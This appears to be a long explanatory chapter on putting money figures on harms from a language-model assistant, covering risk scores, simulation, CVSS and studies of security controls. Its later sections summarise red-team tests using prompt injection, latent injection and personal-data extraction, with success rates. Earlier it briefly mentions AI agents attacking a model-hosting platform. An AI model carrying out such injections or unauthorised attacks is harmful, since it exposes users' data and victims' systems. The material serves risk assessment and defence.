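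Amazon's shopping site had two outages in March 2026. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports about 120,000 lost orders from the first and 6.3 million from the second. Multiplying those numbers by the average order value would overstate Amazon's loss, because Amazon loses only the profit on an order, and some customers come back and order later. If, for illustration, the profit were $3 an order and a third of the customers came back, the first outage would cost 80,000 × $3 = $240,000.

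The role of AI in the outages is disputed. According to Business Insider, as quoted in the forum post *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor to the first outage. Amazon said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If the outage would not have happened without that advice, its whole cost belongs in the row for the advice, even though the outdated wiki contributed.

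The shop can estimate the loss from an hour without service in the same way. Suppose 60 customers who would have bought something give up, and 20 of them return later. The shop loses $30 of profit on each of the other 40 and spends $300 of staff time on the repair, so the hour costs it $1,500.

### The average data breach

A shop that has never lost its whole customer file has to estimate the cost from other organisations' breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12 percent more than a year earlier. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed the study.

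According to the e-mail security company Paubox, the study's interviewers ask staff about detection and escalation, notification, response after the breach, and lost business, then assign a cost to each activity. The total therefore includes costs that are never invoiced, such as diverted staff time and departing customers. It covers the cost to the breached organisation and leaves out harm to its customers.

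The study covers only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records. One customer's order is far below that range, so the $4.99 million average doesn't apply to the first row of the shop's list. Dividing the average by the number of records doesn't help much, because a breach that cost exactly the average would come to $1,927 a record at the bottom of the range and $43 at the top.

Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the average also gives no information about how often breaches happen. The average belongs in L, and multiplying it by the number of harmful answers a year would be a serious mistake, because few answers lead to a breach of that size.

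IBM (2026) announced that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. These breaches cost $6 million on average, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of harmful outputs from the victim's own assistant. More than 20 percent of the organisations in the study reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud systems, at 27 percent each.

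The closest figure to the cost of a harmful output is the average cost of model inversion, which is also $6 million. In this attack, someone reconstructs training data from a model's answers. For a small shop, the average is better evidence that such attacks can be expensive than of how much one would cost.

### Why a few losses carry most of the average

A leaked order costs the shop $5,000 on average. Four in five leaks cost $1,200, and the rest, where the customer takes the matter further, cost $20,200. In a year with six leaks, there is a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) that no customer takes the matter further. The shop's records for that year would show an average loss of $1,200 per leak, about a quarter of the long-run average.

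The Open Group says that losses from information systems usually follow a pattern in which most are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. Similarly, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) write in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the harm.

Studies often leave out extreme cases. Paubox explains that the breach study omits breaches of millions of records because their costs would distort the averages. Omitting them makes sense for describing a typical breach, but an expected loss has to include them. If 99 breaches cost $5 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is $14.95 million. Without the largest breach, it is $5 million, about a third as much.

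#### Asking experts for a range

When there are too few past cases to average, an assessor can ask people who have handled similar events to estimate the loss. A range is more useful than a single guess, so the assessor might ask for a low figure that the loss would fall below only one time in twenty, and a high figure that it would exceed only one time in twenty. It is best to ask for these before asking for a typical loss, because people who start with a best guess tend to set the low and high figures too close to it.

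Experts' ranges are often too narrow. The assessor can check for this by first asking each expert for ranges on questions with known answers, such as the costs of past incidents. About nine in ten of the ranges should contain the true value. If only five in ten do, the expert needs to give wider ranges.

Suppose an expert thinks that a leak of the shop's whole customer file would cost between $50,000 and $1.25 million. A common choice for skewed losses is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The two figures then determine the average:

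median = √(low × high) = $250,000

σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29 = 0.98

average = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $400,000

Here σ measures the spread, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations spanned by the middle 90 percent of a bell curve. Rare, expensive leaks raise the average well above the median. The costliest one in twenty would account for about a quarter of the average.

The result is sensitive to the high figure, which experts know least about. If a second expert agrees about the $50,000 but puts the high figure at $2.5 million, the average rises to about $717,000. The assessor could give the two experts equal weight and use $560,000, but should first ask why they disagree, because one may have thought of a lawsuit that the other forgot. The shop in this example keeps the first expert's $400,000. It should also keep the range, which it needs to simulate the total loss.

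The lognormal distribution is an assumption. It can fit any two figures exactly, so its fit here is not evidence for it, and the experts have not estimated how bad the worst one in a thousand leaks would be.

### What insurers will cover

An insurance premium could be evidence of expected loss, because an insurer that charges too little loses money. If a policy costs $15,000 a year and the insurer expects to pay out 60 percent of its premiums in claims, it expects about $9,000 a year in covered losses from a typical customer paying that premium.

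Insurance prices for AI errors are hard to find because few insurers sell the cover. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, which is the most it will pay rather than an estimate of anyone's loss. Insurers often decide on AI policies by running simulations to test how likely errors are. Specialist insurers also told the newspaper that the largest AI companies face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, but these insurers sell cover and may benefit from high estimates.

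Other insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 US states by mid-2026. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes the standard wordings behind many of them. The broadest standard wording, from January 2026, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise out of generative AI. The insurer Berkley has an even broader "absolute" exclusion for any claim attributable to anyone's use of AI.

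These exclusions are weak evidence that the losses are large. Insurers may also avoid a risk because they have too few past claims to set a price, and Bloomberg Law mentions the industry's limited loss history. The exclusions matter more for who pays. A shop that expected its insurer to cover an injury claim may have to pay the whole claim itself after its next renewal. The total loss across everyone affected is the same either way, because insurance only changes who bears it.

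Insurance cover may also depend on how the output led to the harm. In the National Law Review's example, an AI note-taker adds a made-up critical detail to the notes of a consultation, and the patient is misdiagnosed and dies. If a physician read the note and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice, and the professional liability policy should pay. If the made-up detail went straight into a prescription order, with no human error, cover is less certain.

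Victims of an agent's attack may be better insured against its costs than the agent's operator. In *When AI Goes Rogue*, the law firm Stewarts (2026) discusses the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible, so a victim could claim for data restoration and lost business. The operator's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover its liability to the victim.

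### Money against scores from 1 to 5

Many assessors score each risk instead of estimating its cost in money. Linder and colleagues sort the potential harm from a request into five levels described in words, from "negligible or none" to "critical to catastrophic". At the middle level, for instance, financial losses are significant and recovery takes months. Scales like this are ordinal, which means that a higher level is worse but the distance between levels has no fixed size.

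Problems begin when someone does arithmetic with the scores. Suppose the shop scores its five rows on these scales:

| Score | Times a year | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under $100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | $100 to $1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 to 100 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 5 | Over 100 | Over $100,000 |

It then compares the scores with the expected losses:

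| Harmful output | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year | Scores | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows one customer's order to another | 6 | $5,000 | $30,000 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 |
| States a wrong refund policy | 150 | $40 | $6,000 | 5 and 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Issues an unwarranted refund | 60 | $80 | $4,800 | 4 and 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Stops the service for an hour | 2 | $1,500 | $3,000 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 |
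| Leaks customer records in bulk | 0.05 | $400,000 | $20,000 | 1 and 5 | 6 | 5 |

Multiplying the scores gives the hour without service a 9, which ties for the highest, even though it has the smallest expected loss. The bulk leak gets 5, although its expected loss is more than six times as large, and it would still get 5 if it cost $40 million instead. Adding the scores also ranks the hour without service above the unwarranted refunds, 6 to 5, although the refunds have the larger expected loss.

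Adding the scores distorts the result less here because each step on these scales is roughly a factor of ten. The National Bureau of Standards used the same property in 1979 when it added positions on its two scales, but it then converted the result back into dollars. This property doesn't justify multiplying the scores. Even with adding, two rows with the same pair of scores can differ a hundredfold in expected loss, because each score covers a tenfold range.

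Louis Anthony Cox made the general argument in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a rating to each combination of frequency and severity. Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. When more frequent harms tend to be less severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random ones. The shop's list roughly fits that pattern, and many language model deployments probably do too.

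Averaging has a similar problem. Linder and colleagues suggest that when a reply could support several attacks, an assessor might average the estimates or take the worst. If one attack is at level 1 and another at level 5, the average is 3, or "medium", which describes neither attack, while taking the worst gives 5 however unlikely that attack may be.

Scores do have advantages. A team can score a hundred rows in an afternoon, while a good estimate in money may take days for a single row. Scores also don't look more precise than they are. An assessor who can't tell whether a leak would cost $10,000 or $100,000 shouldn't write $43,217, and The Open Group criticises tools that report risks with more precision than their inputs support. Linder and colleagues present their framework as structured expert judgement and don't claim that it measures objectively.

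A range in money also avoids false precision, and it can still be multiplied by a frequency. A practical compromise is to score every row first, then estimate the loss in money for those that might matter. These should include any row that scores 5 for frequency or loss, whatever the sum or product of its two scores.

### Injury and loss of dignity

Some harms have no market price. The tribunal awarded Moffatt a fare difference, interest and fees, but nothing for the strain of arguing about a refund while grieving. A court might award money for distress in another case, but that would depend on the country's laws and on whether the victim sues.

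To value a death, governments often start with what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. An assessor could use that amount for the patient in the National Law Review's example. The hospital's own loss might be a much smaller settlement, or nothing if nobody discovered the error.

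There are good objections to this method. Poorer people can afford to pay less, so an assessor who relies on what victims would pay will put a lower price on the same injury when the victim is poorer. Using one amount for everyone avoids this problem. Accepting a small risk for money is also different from agreeing to an injury that is sure to happen. Harms to dignity are even harder to price, because someone whom a chatbot has demeaned for their ethnicity may reasonably refuse to name any amount.

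An assessor can report such harms in their own units, for example "0.02 expected deaths and 40 degrading replies a year", next to the amount in money. The decision-maker then has to weigh them openly. The shop could also set a limit, such as not deploying any model that encourages self-harm in more than a stated share of tests, however much money the model would save.

A rough estimate of what a harmful output costs is often enough to make a decision. In the earlier choice between two models, model B was $8,000 a year cheaper before counting insults, but it insulted 80 more customers, so the two models cost the same if each insult costs $100. The shop only has to decide whether preventing an insult is worth more than $100.

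## How are the losses combined into one figure?

Once every row has a frequency and a loss, the assessor multiplies and adds. The shop's five expected losses, from $30,000 for single leaked orders to $3,000 for hours without service, come to $63,800 a year. A larger shop with the same five rows shows more clearly what such a sum can hide. Its invented figures are:

| Harmful output | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
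|---|---|---|---|
| Shows one customer's order to another | 20 | $500 | $10,000 |
| States a wrong refund policy | 1,000 | $40 | $40,000 |
| Issues an unwarranted refund | 100 | $120 | $12,000 |
| Stops the service for an hour | 6 | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| Leaks customer records in bulk | 0.01 | $4,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Sum | | | $120,000 |

The shop will probably never have a year that costs $120,000. In 99 years out of 100 there is no bulk leak, and the shop loses about $80,000. In the other year it loses about $4.08 million. There is a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten years will pass without a leak. A manager who relied on the accounts for those years would see an average annual loss of $80,000 and conclude that the estimate was 50 percent too high.

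The total also depends heavily on how often a bulk leak happens, which is the frequency the shop has the least evidence for. The total is $84,000 if a bulk leak happens once in 1,000 years and $480,000 if it happens once in ten years. A 20% error in the number of wrong refund policies changes the total by only $8,000.

Suppose three experts estimate the yearly frequency of a bulk leak at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the shop trusts them equally. The expected loss depends on the average frequency, 0.037, which gives a combined figure of $228,000. Using the middle estimate instead would give $120,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from the most pessimistic expert's estimate.

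### Counting each loss once

The bulk leak damages both confidentiality and availability. If one analyst enters the full $4 million under confidentiality and another enters it again under availability, the leak adds $80,000 instead of $40,000 to the total, which rises to $160,000. The mistake is easy to miss because each subtotal looks reasonable by itself.

Each event should have one row, with its whole cost, including any lawsuits, divided among the properties it damages. If $3.5 million of the bulk leak's cost comes from the disclosure and $500,000 from shutting down the assistant, the leak adds $35,000 a year to confidentiality losses and $5,000 to availability losses, and the total stays at $120,000.

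If several events share a cost, such as the yearly fee of a firm that investigates leaks, the assessor should split it among their rows or leave it out of all of them. The shop can test its rows by checking that each invoice from last year's incidents belongs in exactly one place.

Some losses also limit each other. A customer who leaves after a leak can't leave again after an outage, so two rows that both include the profit from that customer overstate the loss slightly. The effect is larger for losses that could close the business. If the shop is worth $3 million, a $4 million leak bankrupts it, and creditors and customers bear the remaining $1 million. The row then contributes $30,000 to a total for the shop's owners and $40,000 to a total for everyone affected.

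### Losses that come together

Expected losses add up correctly even when the events depend on each other. For any two yearly losses X and Y,

average of (X + Y) = average of X + average of Y

The spread around the average doesn't add up so simply. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and

variance of (X + Y) = variance of X + variance of Y + 2 × covariance of X and Y

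The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to be high in the same years. It is zero if they are independent.

The same thing happens within a single row. The larger shop expects 1,000 costly wrong answers about refunds a year. If these errors occur independently, there will be between about 940 and 1,060 of them in most years, costing between about $37,600 and $42,400 in total.

Now suppose that the wrong answers all come from one cause. In one year out of ten, somebody puts an outdated refund policy among the documents the assistant reads, and the assistant gives 10,000 costly wrong answers before anyone notices. In the other nine years it gives none. The average is still 1,000 answers and $40,000 a year, so the total risk figure doesn't change. But the shop now has to pay $400,000 in a single year. If it has $150,000 in the bank, it can't cover that loss, although it could easily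 cover the yearly losses from separate mistakes.

A single cause can also produce losses in more than one row. If the outdated policy also leads the assistant to pay unwarranted refunds, and all of those refunds fall in the same year, the losses in the two rows total $520,000 for that year.

Losses from a language model's outputs are likely to be linked because every answer comes from the same model, system prompt and documents. A hundred human clerks would probably not all misread a policy in the same way on the same day. An assessor should therefore list what many outputs share and, for each item, identify which rows' losses would rise together if it were faulty.

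### Simulating a year

To find out how bad a year could be, an assessor can simulate many years on a computer. This technique is known as Monte Carlo simulation. For each simulated year, the program does the following:

1. It decides at random whether each shared cause occurs. The wrong document, for instance, occurs with a probability of 10 percent.
2. It draws a number of occurrences for each row, given those causes.
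3. It draws a loss for each occurrence from the range that the assessor estimated for that row.
4. It adds up the losses and records the total for the year.

After 100,000 simulated years, the average will be close to $120,000, which the shop already knew from the sum. The new information is in the individual years. If the shop keeps the loss per occurrence fixed, there are four main kinds of year, which are simple enough to check by hand:

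| Kind of year | Share of years | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong document, no bulk leak | 89.1 percent | $40,000 |
| Wrong document only | 9.9 percent | $440,000 |
| Bulk leak only | 0.9 percent | $4,040,000 |
| Both | 0.1 percent | $4,440,000 |

The assessor can use these results to draw a loss exceedance curve, a graph of the probability that the year's loss exceeds each amount. For this shop, the probability is 10.9 percent for $100,000, 1 percent for $1 million and 0.1 percent for $4.2 million. The curve falls in steps in this simplified case, but it would be smooth if the cost of a leak could vary.

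The curve can show differences between controls that have the same effect on the total. Halving the number of wrong answers saves $20,000 a year, and so does halving the frequency of bulk leaks. But only halving the frequency of leaks lowers the chance of losing more than $1 million, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A shop that couldn't survive a loss of that size should probably prefer the control on leaks.

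#### Measuring the tail

Managers often want one number for bad years. A common choice is a percentile, which finance calls the value at risk. The shop's 95th percentile is $440,000, so its loss is at or below about that amount in at least 95 percent of years. This figure does not measure how bad the remaining years are. If the bulk leak cost $40 million instead of $4 million, the 95th percentile would still be $440,000.

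The average loss in the worst 5 percent of years, known as the expected shortfall, does respond to the size of the leak. One fifth of those years have a bulk leak and cost about $4.08 million on average. The other four fifths have only the wrong document and cost $440,000. The expected shortfall is therefore

0.2 × $4,080,000 + 0.8 × $440,000 = $1,168,000

With a $40 million leak, it would be about $8.4 million.

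Percentiles also can't be added across rows. If two independent harms each have a 4 percent chance of costing $1 million in a year, the 95th percentile of each is zero, because each costs nothing in 96 percent of years. The chance that at least one occurs is 7.84 percent, so the 95th percentile of the two together is $1 million. An assessor has to simulate the whole list and then take the percentile of the total.

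Simulating rare losses takes many runs. In 1,000 simulated years the shop can expect about ten bulk leaks, but it could easily get six or fourteen, and the average yearly loss would typically be off by about $13,000. With 100,000 years, the typical error falls to about $1,300. But more runs don't correct a wrong input. If the true frequency of leaks is 0.1 a year, a simulation that uses 0.01 will underestimate the losses from them, however many years it covers.

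### Sums built from the steps of an attack

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has applied simulation to a related problem: the damage from cyberattacks that people carry out with a language model's help. These losses fall mostly on strangers to the model's operator. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. For each scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small companies, they calculate

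risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

An attack consists of several steps, so they break P(success) down further. If the attacker must complete every step, they multiply the probabilities, each one conditional on success so far. If either of two independent methods will do, they use

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Suppose a deceptive e-mail gets an attacker into a company's network 30 percent of the time, and a software flaw does so 20 percent of the time. An attacker who can try both gets in with a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Adding the two would give 0.50, because it double-counts the cases where both methods work. If a quarter of those who get in run their malicious program, P(success) is 0.11. If 50 attackers each make ten attempts a year and each success does $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is $5.5 million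 a year.

Double counting can also make such a total too low. If an expert allows for antivirus software when estimating the chance of getting in and again when estimating the chance of running the program, P(success) comes out too small. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that could fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers.

#### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, mostly from past incidents. They then ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and says how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. One scenario can take people who know both AI and security up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried using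 language models in place of experts.

As a check, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers notice bad numbers, but the test was small, with only one reviewer, and it can't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

In each run, the simulation draws every number from the same expert's ranges, so it never combines one person's optimism about attackers with another's pessimism about damage. It then calculates the expected loss from those numbers. The results vary only because the experts are uncertain about the inputs, not because losses vary by chance from year to year.

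The result therefore differs from a loss exceedance curve. If the larger shop were certain of every frequency and loss in its table, this kind of simulation would return $120,000 every time, even though actual years could cost $40,000 or $4 million. Murray and colleagues write that their approach probably underestimates the total when extreme losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. They also mention a possible extension, a two-level simulation in which an outer loop would draw the uncertain inputs, such as a leak frequency between 0.001 and 0.1, and an inner loop would simulate many years for each draw.

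The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), presents nine scenarios. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI, and significantly higher again with hypothetical systems that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks used. In the models, AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions for now, which is sensible because they rest mainly on expert judgement that nobody has yet checked against later attacks.

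#### Do attackers and defenders spoil the sum?

One critic of SaferAI's method objects to multiplying the number of attackers, attempts, success rate and damage, then adding up the results over techniques and targets. The critic argues that if an attack pays well, more people will try it, and if companies lose too much money, they will spend more on defence and the easiest targets will run out. The critic would rather show security experts the model and ask them directly how much damage they expect in a year.

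Expected losses still add despite this objection, but multiplying averages can give the wrong figure for each loss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model makes an attack easy. If it does, 100 people try and 20 percent succeed. If it doesn't, ten people try and 2 percent succeed. Multiplying the average number of attackers, 55, by the average success rate, 11 percent, gives about six successes. The correct average is (20 + 0.2) / 2, or about ten. Defenders' reactions could instead make the product of the averages too high.

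Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this link, although they expect more people to attack as success becomes more likely. SaferAI's researchers replied to the critic that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. When experts answer a broad question, they may each have a different scenario in mind without realising it. A single estimate of total damage also doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, which the researchers want to know so they can decide which defences to strengthen. They could model the links between factors, but they would then have to ask experts for more estimates, which might be poor.

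In partial reply, the critic can fairly say that experts who agree on all the narrow questions but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the answers, and that a fixed formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. Murray and colleagues themselves note that experts may imagine different mechanisms even for narrow questions, and that the combined result may then describe no coherent scenario. SaferAI's researchers hope to use both approaches and compare them, which seems right because a large gap between the two totals would show where to look for a missing factor.

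For the shop, the objection matters most in rows where somebody gains from the harm. A wording that reliably produces a $120 refund will spread. If 2,000 people use it in the week before the shop notices and switches off the refund tool, the row's loss for that year is $240,000 instead of $12,000. The shop can add this kind of spread to its simulation as a shared cause with its own probability. Wrong answers to honest customers don't need this adjustment, because nobody is trying to cause more of them.

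### Other rules for combining the three properties

#### The highest rating

The US government has a simpler rule for its own computer systems. Under the federal standard FIPS 199, from 2004, an agency separately rates the potential impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. FIPS 200, from 2006, then gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings. A system rated low, low and high is a high-impact system, and so is one rated high on all three.

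This rule works well for its purpose, choosing a minimum set of security controls. An agency that needs strong protection for one property shouldn't settle for weaker controls even if the other two matter less. But the rule measures risk poorly. If the shop's assistant is rated high for both confidentiality and availability, removing all the risk to availability leaves the overall rating unchanged. The rule also doesn't account for how often anything happens, so it can't give a yearly loss.

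#### The CVSS formula

Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry scale for software flaws, takes a middle course between the highest rating and a sum. An analyst rates the effect of a flaw on each property as none, low or high, and the system converts each rating into a weight. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines the weights as

impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

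The weight for "high" is 0.56. One high rating therefore gives 0.56, two give 1 − 0.44² = 0.806, and three give 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915. The second high rating adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.11. Three high ratings score only about 1.6 times as much as one, whereas three equal financial losses would total three times as much as one.

The formula has the same form as the one for an attacker with two ways in, which suits probabilities of independent events. The weights here are severity scores, so the resemblance is no reason to trust the result as a measure of loss.

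The system calculates the final score by multiplying the impact by 6.42 and adding a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit. (It uses a different formula if the damage reaches beyond the flawed component's security boundary.) For a flaw that is as easy to exploit as possible, high ratings for one, two and three of the harms give scores of 7.5, 9.1 and 9.8 out of 10. The score adds a rough stand-in for likelihood to the damage, whereas an expected loss multiplies the damage by its likelihood.

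A user can adjust the three weights to reflect their own priorities. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, multiplies a weight by 1.5 if the property is especially important to the user and by 0.5 if it matters little. A high rating for confidentiality then counts for 0.84 or 0.28 instead of 0.56. In NIST's version of the adjusted formula, the combined impact can't exceed 0.915.

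The equation looks arbitrary because its designers fitted it to experts' opinions. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain in a NIST report that the specialists who maintain the system sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity, set a range of scores for each level, and then looked for an equation that would put the flaws in the right ranges. To test the equation, the researchers had twelve of these specialists compare 66 common types of flaw. They then looked for scores that fully agreed with the specialists' combined judgement, and found the set that was closest to the equation's scores. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, so the equation reproduces expert opinion about severity well. The researchers didn't test whether flaws with higher scores cost anyone more money.

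FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the system, excludes monetary losses from the system's scope. It also tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case. A bulk leak of the shop's records would get the same high rating for confidentiality whether it cost $400,000 or $40 million. Since each score describes one flaw, an assessor can't add the scores of ten flaws to get the risk of a deployment.

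#### What version 4.0 changed

In version 3.1, if a flaw in one system damages another, the analyst rates only the system that is harmed more. Under *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, which FIRST released in November 2023, analysts rate confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and once for the systems affected after it. This suits language models that act through tools. If the shop's assistant sends malicious code to a courier company, an analyst can record both the harm to the courier and the harm to the shop.

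The new version also drops the formula for combining the ratings. FIRST (2023) grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets and had experts compare them. Software now finds a flaw's score mainly by looking up its set in a table. This method doesn't assume that severity follows a simple equation, but it makes it harder to see how each rating affects the score. The score still isn't an amount that can be added to others.

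An assessor might reasonably use any of these ratings to decide which flaws to fix first. Of the rules, only adding the losses gives a total in money that counts the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability in full.

### Controls that change several rows

The shop will often use its total to decide whether a control is worth buying. A control can affect rows other than the one it is meant to improve, so the shop needs to check them all. *One Risk Down, Another Up* measured these side effects in 32 language models that had received a defence for safety, fairness or privacy. The researchers trained 18 of the models themselves, and the developers of various defences had published the other 14.

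Each defended model was compared with its undefended original on risks that the defence didn't target. Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1 percent) showed a statistically significant change. The untargeted risk rose in 83 of those and fell in 45. If the defences had no side effects, a 5 percent significance test would produce about eight significant changes by chance.

Whether a defence increased or reduced other risks depended on the defence and the model. Among the models the researchers trained, fairness defences mostly increased other risks, while safety defences reduced them about twice as often as they increased them. One privacy defence made a small Llama model 35 percent more likely to comply with harmful requests but made a larger Llama model 12 percent less likely to. A shop therefore can't assume that a defence will have the same side effects on its own model as in a published test of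 a different one.

The combined figure also depends on the choice of test. After a safety defence was applied, a Mistral model responded to direct requests for private information just as before. But it leaked 60 percent more e-mail addresses than before the defence when researchers used prompts designed to extract them from its training data. A shop that tested only with direct requests would have left its confidentiality rows unchanged.

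These results come from small and medium-sized open models (1 to 13 billion parameters) and from defences that alter the model itself. The study left out separate filters on inputs and outputs, which many operators rely on. Some of the significant changes were only a few percent. Even so, the results are good evidence that an assessor should test the whole list again after retraining a model. In four selected cases, the researchers instead gave the original model a similar amount of training on school mathematics. The risk then rose less or fell, so retraining alone doesn't seem to explain those increases.

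Suppose the larger shop retrains its assistant and halves the number of wrong refund policies. The loss in that row falls by $20,000 a year. If retraining also makes leaks of single orders 60 percent more common, those leaks cost another $6,000, and the net saving is $14,000. If bulk leaks become 60 percent more common as well, they add $24,000, and the total loss rises from $120,000 before retraining to $130,000.

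The savings from several controls don't simply add up either. Two filters that each stop 80 percent of wrong refund policies would each save $32,000 alone, but the whole row costs only $40,000. If the filters miss answers independently of each other, together they stop 96 percent, and the second filter saves another $6,400. If they miss the same answers, the second saves nothing. The shop should therefore calculate the total with the first filter in place before deciding how much the second is worth.

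## What have published assessments of whole systems found?

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) used test results to calculate total harm in money. They tested a small question-answering system, put a price on five kinds of failure, and compared three controls by how much each lowered the total. Assessors of Google's Gemini assistants and of a healthcare assistant rated the risks without adding them up, so their results do not measure the same thing.

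### From 915 tests to a total

The system answered questions using a store of 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. For each question, a program searched the store and passed any sufficiently similar lines to the model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. If no line was similar enough, the model answered without data from the store.

The researchers attacked the system with garak, an open-source testing tool. It can send a model thousands of hostile prompts in one run, according to *garak* (2024), the paper that describes it. They ran five classes of test:

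- Personal data: attempts to get names and numbers out of the store, using a test that the researchers wrote themselves.
- Latent injection: instructions buried in the text that the system retrieves.
- Prompt injection: instructions in the user's own message.
- Divergence: attempts to make the model repeat strings that the attacker supplies.
- Attack generation: prompts that a second model writes to provoke failures.

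They converted the counts into probabilities with Laplace's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the loss from a successful attack they used a triangular distribution, which needs only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. Its average is

average = (lowest + most likely + highest) / 3

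| Class of test | Lowest loss | Most likely | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $185,000 |
| Latent injection | $1,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $73,667 |
| Prompt injection | $1,000 | $10,000 | $150,000 | $53,667 |
| Attack generation | $500 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $35,167 |
| Divergence | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $3,700 |

A computer then ran 10,000 Monte Carlo trials. In each trial it decided at random whether the attack succeeded and, if so, drew a loss from the triangle. Multiplying each probability by the average loss gives nearly the same expected losses as the simulation:

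| Class of test | Successes | Probability | Expected loss by hand | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 of 50 | 0.981 | $181,442 | $181,223 |
| Latent injection | 160 of 160 | 0.994 | $73,212 | $73,310 |
| Prompt injection | 500 of 500 | 0.998 | $53,560 | $53,718 |
| Attack generation | 1 of 25 | 0.074 | $2,605 | $2,598 |
| Divergence | 138 of 180 | 0.764 | $2,826 | $2,863 |
| Total | | | $313,645 | $313,712 |

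The simulation also produces a loss exceedance curve for each class of attack. Moulton and colleagues didn't draw one for all the classes combined, so their curves can't show how likely a very expensive combination of attacks would be.

#### The shape of the losses

A triangular average depends heavily on its highest value. For personal data, the highest value of $500,000 contributes $166,667 of the $185,000 average, so doubling it would raise the average to about $352,000. Moulton and colleagues say they took the values from IBM's 2024 report on data breaches, but they don't explain how they derived a separate range for each class of attack from the cost of whole breaches.

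The triangle also fits badly with the usual pattern of many small losses and a few large ones. Only 9 percent of the simulated personal-data losses fall below the "most likely" value of $50,000, because the triangle slopes down slowly from there to $500,000. A lognormal distribution with 90 percent of losses between $5,000 and $500,000 would have a median of $50,000 and an average of about $133,000. Using it instead of the triangle would lower the average by about a quarter and the median by about two-thirds.

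### What the controls saved

Moulton and colleagues repeated the tests with each of three controls.

Access control normally checks who is asking before it releases a document. The researchers modelled it by making the personal data unavailable to the search altogether. For redaction, Microsoft's Presidio software found and replaced sensitive details in the retrieved text before it reached the model. Output guardrails, built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checked each finished answer against a set of rules and replaced any that broke them.

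| | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data (50 tests) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection (160) | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection (500) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
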